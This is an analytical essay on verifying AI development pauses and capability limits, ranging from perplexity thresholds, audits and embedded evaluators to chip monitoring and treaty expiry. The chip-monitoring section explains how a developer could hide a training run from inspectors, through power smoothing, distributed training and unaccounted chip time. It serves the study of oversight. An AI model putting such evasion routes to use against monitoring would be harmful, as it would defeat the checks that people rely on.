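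Perplexity improves on a compute cap by also capturing progress from better algorithms, but it misses progress made after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, although reasoning and other later training had made OpenAI's models far more capable. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a clearly better score. A limit just below GPT-4's score could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable GPT-5.2. A company that reached such a limit could shift its spending to later training and keep improving its models.

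Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and averages an error of 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and averages 1.0. Both have a total error of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much weaker. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead.

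InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI calculated its scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Testing on code also creates a loophole, since a company could leave most code out of pretraining, get a worse score, and teach the model to program later. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same data and reported a score of 0.819. That shows a shared test is possible, at least between companies that trust each other with the data and use the same tokens.

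Later thresholds would be harder to set than the first. No model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki says that nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger jumps in intelligence, so the thresholds would have to get closer together and small measurement errors would matter more.

#### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

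Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

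Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Tech Trenches makes much the same criticism. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

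That criticism is a little harsh for a first proposal. One company can't set a common standard alone, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. But until somebody fills in those details, the limit is too vague for any company to break, so nobody can rely on it.

Altman also says the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Perplexity measures only the model, so the proposal would also need a way to measure human capabilities. If that measure included what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise human capabilities and therefore the limit on its successor.

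### Reviews on a calendar

The EU's AI Act relies on scheduled reviews. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on matters including whether to add whole new areas to the high-risk list. It must review the entire Act by August 2029 and then every four years.

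When reviews follow a fixed schedule, a company can't avoid one by hiding an accident or failing a test on purpose, but a serious accident doesn't bring a review forward either. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 256-fold between one four-yearly report and the next. The yearly assessments are more frequent but cover only the two lists.

Article 112 also requires the Commission to review the rules but to propose amendments only "if necessary", and Parliament and the Council would still have to pass them. Until then the rules stay the same, even if they are out of date. A legislature could combine scheduled and triggered reviews by requiring one every year and an extra one within, say, 60 days of a serious incident.

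### A worked model from aviation

A good trigger has to specify what counts as a change and who must prove that it matters. Aviation has detailed rules on both. Engineers use software tools to help certify the software on aircraft, for instance to check code automatically, and a faulty tool could let a dangerous error through. Under a standard called DO-330, the tools therefore have to qualify for this use. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

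- If the tool, its requirements, its supporting records and the environment it runs in are all the same, the qualification stands.
- If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands provided the company shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply.
- If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify it, but only for the aspects that an impact analysis shows the change affects.

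A change of any size requires requalification if it affects how the tool's output supports the certification, and doesn't otherwise.

A similar rule could have added to the checks on OpenAI's largest training run. The company put the run on hold in August 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, before the separate pause in September. OpenAI reported encouraging tests of Astra when it announced the restart, but the run was for future versions of the model. Under the aviation approach, a future version would count as a changed tool, so OpenAI would have had to explain which of Astra's results still applied to the new version and repeat the other tests. Giving an unchanged model access to the internet would count as a new environment, and the company would have to prove that its earlier safety findings still held there.

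The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company tests its model after each change, and the tests show that the model is still safe in 20% of cases, show that it isn't in another 20%, and are inconclusive in the remaining 60%. The company must stop in 80% of cases if it has to prove safety, but in only 20% if the regulator has to prove danger.

Zietsman uses the aviation rules to argue for his own framework for the documents that instruct AI systems, but he doesn't think the rules for aircraft software can simply apply to AI models. Those rules depend on engineers being able to trace a program's behaviour to its requirements, while a model's behaviour comes from training and can vary even when the input is the same. An impact analysis would therefore be much less reliable for a model, because a little extra training might affect abilities that nobody thought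 to test. A cautious regulator might ask developers to repeat every test after every change, which would be very slow for models that are updated every few weeks.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of medical software that uses AI submit a plan that defines in advance which changes they may make to an algorithm and what level of performance would oblige them to return to the agency. An AI developer could likewise agree before training which changes would need no new review. It would then have less reason to draw the line in its own favour, because it would not yet know which changes it would want to make.

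## Independent checks: who can see whether the commitment is kept

A plan agreed before training can bind a developer only if an outsider can see whether the developer followed it. To check a promise to wait, the outsider has to establish five facts: what the developer originally planned, when the wait began, what the developer did during it, when it ended and, if it was extended, on what grounds. The table applies these to Anthropic's delayed pretraining run.

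| Fact to establish | What the public has | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic planned to start in November | Amodei's word, and a mention of a delay in the prospectus | A schedule that an outsider received before November |
| The delay began when the run would otherwise have started | Amodei's word | Records showing that chips and data were ready for the run |
| Anthropic did not pretrain the new model during the delay | Nothing | Logs of what the company's chips were doing |
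| Pretraining starts in January or later | Nothing until the company announces it | The first dated records of the run |
| The state of the safety work decides whether the delay is extended | A promise to extend if the company isn't satisfied | A written standard from before the delay, and the test results |

The company holds everything in the last column. The first row is the hardest to repair afterwards. A company that had always meant to start in January could announce a delay from November without changing its plans, and an inspector who arrived in December would find what the company had promised. So someone has to record the plan before any delay is announced. A developer could give an outside body its planned start dates every quarter, or publish a cryptographic hash of its schedule, a short code that would expose any later change to the document without revealing its contents. The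 developer could still file plans it knew were too ambitious so that it could claim delays later, though people would notice if it kept missing its planned dates.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" as a first step towards slowing AI development. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

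Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports, access to its internal systems. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the models). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share even this when the stakes justify it.

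These exclusions are one reason for the complaint that the access isn't really what an employee would have. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not entirely held up in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. But the exclusions matter little for checking a delay, because an evaluator can see that a model's training hasn't started without access to customer data or the model's design.

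METR could probably also publish what it saw. In a separate report in November, it listed three unreleased Anthropic models by codename and gave the months their training finished, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If those dates could be published, it would be hard to argue that the start date of the delayed run must stay secret. The six evaluators were also inside the company before November and might have been able to see the original schedule then. A short public statement from them in January would answer much of Tech Trenches' objection.

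#### What METR saw and what it could say

A different METR team wrote the November report, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, lists what the team received: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, test scores of unreleased models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with staff. Anyone checking a training pause would ask for similar records.

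Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on removed material, which the conclusions did. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. The cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so readers can't check METR's finding that it saw nothing likely to hold back progress over the next year.

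ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot." He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could make the risks worse by helping other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker reason to hide a date.

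Even with these cuts, the public learned something from METR that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

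Anthropic can't veto the embedded team's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

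#### How far the banking precedent goes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. It also needs the companies' goodwill to get access. So far, it doesn't seem to have lost that goodwill by criticizing them. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought revealed little about risk. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in August and again in October.

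Bank examiners have more power than embedded evaluators but can usually tell the public less. They work for the government, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop an activity. But they generally have to keep their findings confidential. METR, an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, can publish its findings, but it can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no law obliges Anthropic to let it stay.

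Supervisors with the power to give orders may not use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to fix them. Publishing the warnings might have helped, but it might also have set off the run on the bank sooner.

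The team's small size is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners who rotate, while METR's six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Krell's objection applies fully to a general audit of Anthropic's safety, but checking whether one large training run has started is a far smaller job, which one evaluator with access to the right logs could do in an afternoon.

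### Auditors and company boards

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Controls on the company's models, which monitor what they can do and whether they behave as intended during training and use.
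2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

Anthropic describes the third layer as a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord's text is weaker. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. They use "will" just once, to say that they will meet regularly to set standards. CFIUS's agreements with companies have to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the former official thinks the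 accord leaves others to achieve this.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories also set no common auditor or testing method, so each company can decide what its auditor looks at, and readers may not be able to compare the results. Londono, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), still considers the accord a positive step in many ways, as a path towards a standard for self-regulation.

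Neither Business Standard nor Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* mentions an end date or a deadline for hiring an auditor in its summary of the one-page text. If the text sets no deadline, the accord is almost impossible to break, because a company that has no auditor in 2028 can say it still believes it should have one. The companies accept that the measures might one day become law, but they promise nothing about when. Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, without explaining how it would work.

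A board committee has more power than any evaluator, because a board can dismiss the chief executive. The committee could decide in advance what condition would lift a delay, and refuse to let training start until the company has met it. But directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and the public rarely sees their minutes. A dismissal can also be reversed. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also has formal power, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

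#### Licensed auditors

The June 2026 House draft would have required twice-yearly audits by licensed auditors and imposed daily fines for violations. A licence gives the auditor something to lose, because the issuer can revoke it. Together, the licensing and the fines make this the strongest of these checks on paper.

Six-monthly audits suit some commitments better than others. A breach that begins the day after an audit can stay hidden for nearly six months, about three times the limit in the two-developer model for a pause that could end in any month and is expected to last six. A six-week delay could begin and end between two audits, and the auditor would have to reconstruct it from the company's records, so the law would also have to require companies to keep them.

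The other weak point is that companies would hire their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

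The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fixed fee or the repeat measurements. It also concerned chimneys, where a second auditor can repeat the measurement. A second AI auditor has to interpret tests and documents, and may honestly reach a different conclusion. Checking the dates of a training run is closely comparable, however, because two auditors with the same logs should find the same start date. Congress could copy most of the Gujarat design by having a federal office assign auditors and funding them with a levy on the companies.

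### When a false statement becomes expensive

Tech Trenches believed Anthropic's delay was real largely because the company mentioned it in its prospectus. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false or misleading statement that would matter to an investor, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they can show they checked the facts with reasonable care. Several parties therefore had a financial reason to ask whether the delay was real.

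Once a company's shares are trading, investors can sue over a false statement in a blog post, but they generally have to prove that the company made it knowingly or recklessly and that it caused their loss. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. A false claim to have delayed a training run for safety reasons might well violate this law.

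These laws are much better at punishing lies than broken promises. A prospectus has to be true when the offering takes effect. If Anthropic had really decided to delay the run and then changed its mind a month later, the sentence about the delay would still have been true when investors relied on it. American law also gives extra protection to statements about the future if the company warns that things may turn out differently.

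Shareholders are also the wrong people to enforce a pause. Securities law lets them recover what they lost when the share price fell, but if a company secretly started training early and released a better model, the price might rise. People endangered by the broken promise would have no claim under securities law unless they had bought shares and lost money.

A company that wanted to be believed could make fuller use of the law by stating in its quarterly reports, which its chief executive has to certify, the date it began pretraining each frontier model. A false date would then be a false statement about the past. Employees would have a reason to report a false date, because the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties in large cases. Quarterly reports come out weeks or months after the events they cover, too late to stop a breach of a six-week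 delay, but having to certify the date could still deter one.

### Checking the chips

The checks described so far depend on somebody reading the company's records or questioning its staff. Training a frontier model also leaves physical traces, because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

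| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips a company has and where they are | What the chips are doing |
| Satellite images and power data | How large a data centre is and whether it is running | Often, whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Network monitoring | Chips exchanging data in the way that pretraining requires | Training methods that need less communication |
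| Records of training runs | Whether a run was what the company said it was | Runs that the company didn't record |

#### Capacity is visible, use mostly isn't

Outsiders can already estimate how much computing power a site has. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to estimate the power capacity of the largest AI data centres, partly by counting the cooling units outside. A registry would add the number and type of chips. Nvidia has begun to require some customers to use tracking technology, which would make the registry easier to keep up to date.

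A company that pauses training can use the same chips to serve customers, so the data centre's total electricity use hardly changes. The pattern of use can differ, though. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power draw rises and falls together within seconds, whereas the load from customers follows the time of day. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes these swings as a danger to the electricity grid and proposes smoothing them with batteries, software and changes to the chips. A company that follows this advice for good engineering reasons also removes much of the signal that an inspector would look for.

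Inspectors could instead monitor the network between the chips, where pretraining normally causes heavy traffic, but developers are learning to train with less of it. In late 2024 a start-up called Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on computers spread over three continents. That model is tiny by frontier standards, and spreading out a frontier run would make it slower and more expensive, but a company that wanted to hide one could accept some loss of speed.

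Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving customers. A pause that covers only pretraining, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem but leaves the company free to improve its models in other ways.

#### Reconstructing what the chips did

Shavit proposed a more exact method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every large run, including its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to match every fingerprint to a recorded run. To make sure a record is genuine, the inspector would rerun a short stretch of the training and check that it leads from one saved version to the next.

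Checking a small sample of chips can be enough to detect a secret run. If the run uses 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, an inspector who reads the logs of 300 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the inspector knows about all the chips and that the company can't tamper with the logs.

Without such logs, an inspector could ask the company to account for its total chip time, but even small gaps would matter. A company with 500,000 chips has 21 million chip-days in a six-week pause. If its records account for 95% of them, the unexplained 5% would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

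*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several overlapping methods would be much harder to fool than any one of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies, and Ansari (2026) estimates that widespread use of comparable on-chip mechanisms is several years away. Attached devices could come sooner, because companies wouldn't have to replace their chips.

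These methods would all miss most preparations developers can make during a pause, such as improving their algorithms, because such work doesn't require unusual amounts of computing power. Chips that never entered a registry, such as smuggled ones, are another gap. Compute monitoring is therefore best suited to a compute cap or a halt to very large runs, provided the rule specifies how many operations count as large. It can't verify Anthropic's 14-day wait, because the same chips may run the same model on safety work during that time.

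Existing routes are quicker for checking a single company's delay. Compute and training records would prove the delay. Anthropic lists this information among the things it can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive, but an evaluator inside the company can read the records today without new hardware.

### Keeping the checker out of the renewal decision

Verifying that a company has kept its promise to wait doesn't establish whether it should keep waiting, because a company can comply fully with a delay that achieves nothing or break one that it no longer needs.

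METR's November report illustrates how different the two tasks are. It lists the months in which the three unreleased models finished training. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3, and its researchers still disagreed after eleven weeks with the data. The decision to end or extend a pause depends on this second kind of judgement. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't part of the investigating team, thought the report meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

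If an inspectorate set up to verify a temporary limit also helps judge whether the limit is still needed, it may have an interest in the answer, because it loses its purpose if the limit ends. Its staff could honestly find the remaining risks convincing, since they spend their days looking for violations and probably chose the work because they worry about AI. The June draft has this flaw, since the office running the audits would also have written the annual reports that Congress would partly rely on when deciding whether to renew the scheme.

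Private auditors may be too lenient about violations because each wants to keep its client. They may also be too keen to see the law renewed, because their profession earns fees only as long as the law requires audits.

Congress dealt with a related conflict in aviation in 1974 by making the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but the department's Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, so investigators can criticise a rule without having to defend their own earlier decisions. For a temporary AI law, the auditors could determine whether companies had complied. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress and would still exist after the law expired, could assess whether the danger remained.

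Keeping inspectors out of the renewal recommendation has a drawback, because people who have spent months inside a company often understand its risks best. A legislature could let them give evidence on renewal but have someone else make the recommendation. It could also guarantee the inspectorate's budget for a year after the limit's end date, whether or not the limit is renewed. Inspectors who reported that the limit had served its purpose would then have time to find other work, and if the limit lapsed, the inspectorate would still be monitoring the companies when they resumed training.

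## International agreements that end or must be renewed

A legislature that limits AI can fund an inspection agency past the limit's end date and vote again on the limit itself. When states limit AI jointly, there is no legislature above them to do this, so they have to agree in advance how long the limit lasts, who may leave early and what happens if they can't agree on an extension.

If a treaty doesn't say whether or how members can leave, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. A state generally can't leave such a treaty unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if nobody foresaw the change. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify under an AI treaty, but thinks one likely case is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance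 of developing more advanced AI than the members. People already discuss that danger, however, so a government could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen it.

### Why states choose finite terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos disputes the assumption that a state that binds itself for longer is more serious about its promise. Her evidence is a random sample of 234 agreements that states made between 1925 and 2004. *The Continent of International Law* (2016) reports that the typical agreement in the sample has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

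Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, attributes finite terms to uncertainty. Events that nobody can foresee or control may change how much each state gains from an agreement. A state that fears getting stuck with a bad deal may refuse to sign a permanent one, or sign it and break it later. About 60% of the sampled agreements involved a high degree of this uncertainty, and states were more likely to give those agreements a finite term. Separate groups of researchers judged the uncertainty and recorded the terms, so that neither judgement could influence the other.

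Suppose an agreement brings two countries 10 units of benefit a year, which they split 6 to 4. Without it, the first would get 4 and the second 3, so both want to stay. Five years later, the second country has built up its own chip industry and could get 5 alone. If the split is permanent, the second country leaves, although the agreement still produces more (10) than the two would get separately (9). If the agreement is up for renewal, they can change the split to 4.5 and 5.5, which gives each country more than it would get alone.

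The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. A limited term settled the dispute because the exporters could adjust the quotas at each renewal. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one. Koremenos also doubts that the United States would have joined a permanent cartel. It wanted to prop up Latin American economies during the Cold War, and it no longer needed the agreement once that reason had gone.

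A known end date made cooperation unravel in the two-developer game but not under the coffee agreements, probably because the coffee countries expected to negotiate another agreement and keep cooperating after the current one ended. A five-year AI treaty would benefit in the same way only if its members expected another treaty to follow it.

Koremenos's sample is good evidence that states choose finite terms when the future is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that finite terms make states keep their promises, because it records how states designed their agreements, not how well they complied. In her earlier model, from *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), parties gain less from renegotiation when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because they learn little from experience. This could easily happen with AI. If a compute cap passed its third year without a catastrophe, governments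 might not know whether the cap had prevented one or the danger had been small all along.

### Five precedents

The five agreements below limited weapons or nuclear programmes, and each handled its end differently.

| Agreement | Term | Renewal | Early exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until 31 December 1936 | Continued until two years after any member gave notice | None before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on its first possible date |
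| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | One year (US promise) | Each government decided for itself | No rules | The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | 25 years | A majority of members would choose between a fixed and an indefinite extension | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Members made it indefinite in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
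| New START, in force 2011 | Ten years | One extension of up to five years | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Extended in 2021, suspended by Russia in 2023, expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Main limits on enrichment ended after 10 to 15 years | None | UN sanctions could return within 30 days | The US left in 2018; sanctions returned in September 2025 |

#### The naval treaty

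The Washington treaty restricted the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Any member could end the treaty for all five by giving notice, and Japan, which had come to resent the ratio, gave notice in time to end it on the earliest possible date. By then its navy had begun to design the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty's 35,000-ton limit. Designing the ship broke no rule, because the treaty restricted building. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, less than a year after the treaty ended.

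For Britain and the United States, the treaty lapsed too early, since the danger of an arms race had grown. The lapse also fits Koremenos's argument, because Japan had become stronger while the ratio had stayed the same. The treaty required a conference within a year of any notice of termination, but Japan walked out of the London conference after the other powers refused it equality. A date for renegotiation helps only if there is a new bargain that every party prefers to no agreement.

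#### The test moratorium

In August 1958, the United States offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, while it negotiated a test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped. The United States extended its promise to the end of 1959. President Eisenhower then declared that the country was free to test again but would announce any resumption first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

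None of the three tested for the next 20 months, although the American promise had expired. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks, but it didn't begin a major series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

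The Soviet Union abandoned its own promise early, though it could point out that France, an American ally, had begun testing in 1960. The moratorium had lasted much longer than its original term because each side could detect the other's large explosions and respond to them. But neither could easily see the other preparing to test, so the side that planned to leave gained a lead of several months.

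#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to last forever. Italy and West Germany, among others, didn't want to renounce nuclear weapons permanently before they had seen how the treaty worked. The negotiators compromised on a 25-year term, followed by a conference to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, as part of a package that included stronger reviews and a goal of completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

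A temporary measure became permanent, but the members chose this openly, and the danger that had led to the treaty remained. The states without nuclear weapons gave up the ability to threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The test ban is still not in force.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, despite the treaty's permanent term, and tested a bomb in 2006. Finke notes that many states don't recognise the withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, also had an unlimited term, but the United States left it in 2002 after giving notice.

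#### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two countries did so in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation two years later. It said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sharing data, and inspections halted during the pandemic had not resumed, so the United States could no longer verify Russia's compliance as well as before.

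New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms allowed no further extension. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries reached no formal agreement in time. If the limits were still useful, the treaty lapsed too early. A cap on renewals gives governments a reason to negotiate a better successor, but it also means they cannot fall back on the existing treaty if negotiations fail. New START's predecessor, START, left a similar gap when it expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect.

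#### The Iran deal

The 2015 deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear programme. The cap on the number of centrifuges was to last ten years, and the caps on uranium enrichment level and stockpile were to last 15. Critics feared that Iran would wait for the caps to expire. President Trump gave these end dates as one of his reasons for leaving the deal in May 2018, years before any of these caps was due to end. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

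The deal's most original feature was snapback, its procedure for restoring sanctions. The UN Security Council normally needs nine votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under the deal, however, if a participant reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions.

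Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. The power to use snapback would have expired on 18 October, so the Europeans had to use it soon or lose it. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran met conditions such as letting inspectors back in, but the two sides didn't agree.

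Snapback made the threat of sanctions believable because carrying it out no longer depended on Russian or Chinese consent. But it could punish only Iran. When the United States left, Iran had no comparable remedy, and its main response was to break the limits itself. An agreement between two AI powers would need a default that hurts whichever of them leaves.

### How proposed AI agreements would end

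Finke surveyed eight treaties or pairs of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Their exit rules mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. An AI agreement meant to hold back development only until it is safe would also need conditions for ending the agreement itself.

Three recent proposals take different approaches. Finke's treaty has a fixed term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty of unlimited duration, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a proposal called Plan A.

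| Proposal | Duration | If the parties can't agree on what comes next | If a state wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Five years, with a possible two more | The treaty ends | Four months' notice after extraordinary events |
| Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | The halt continues | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its AI chips |
| AI Futures Project | A temporary pause, with superintelligence delayed until 2040 | If the deal breaks down, the parties lose the computing power they have added since it began | Same |

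#### Five years, then a decision

Under Finke's plan, the members would have five years to agree on the conditions that the new organisation proposed for raising the compute cap. If they did not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

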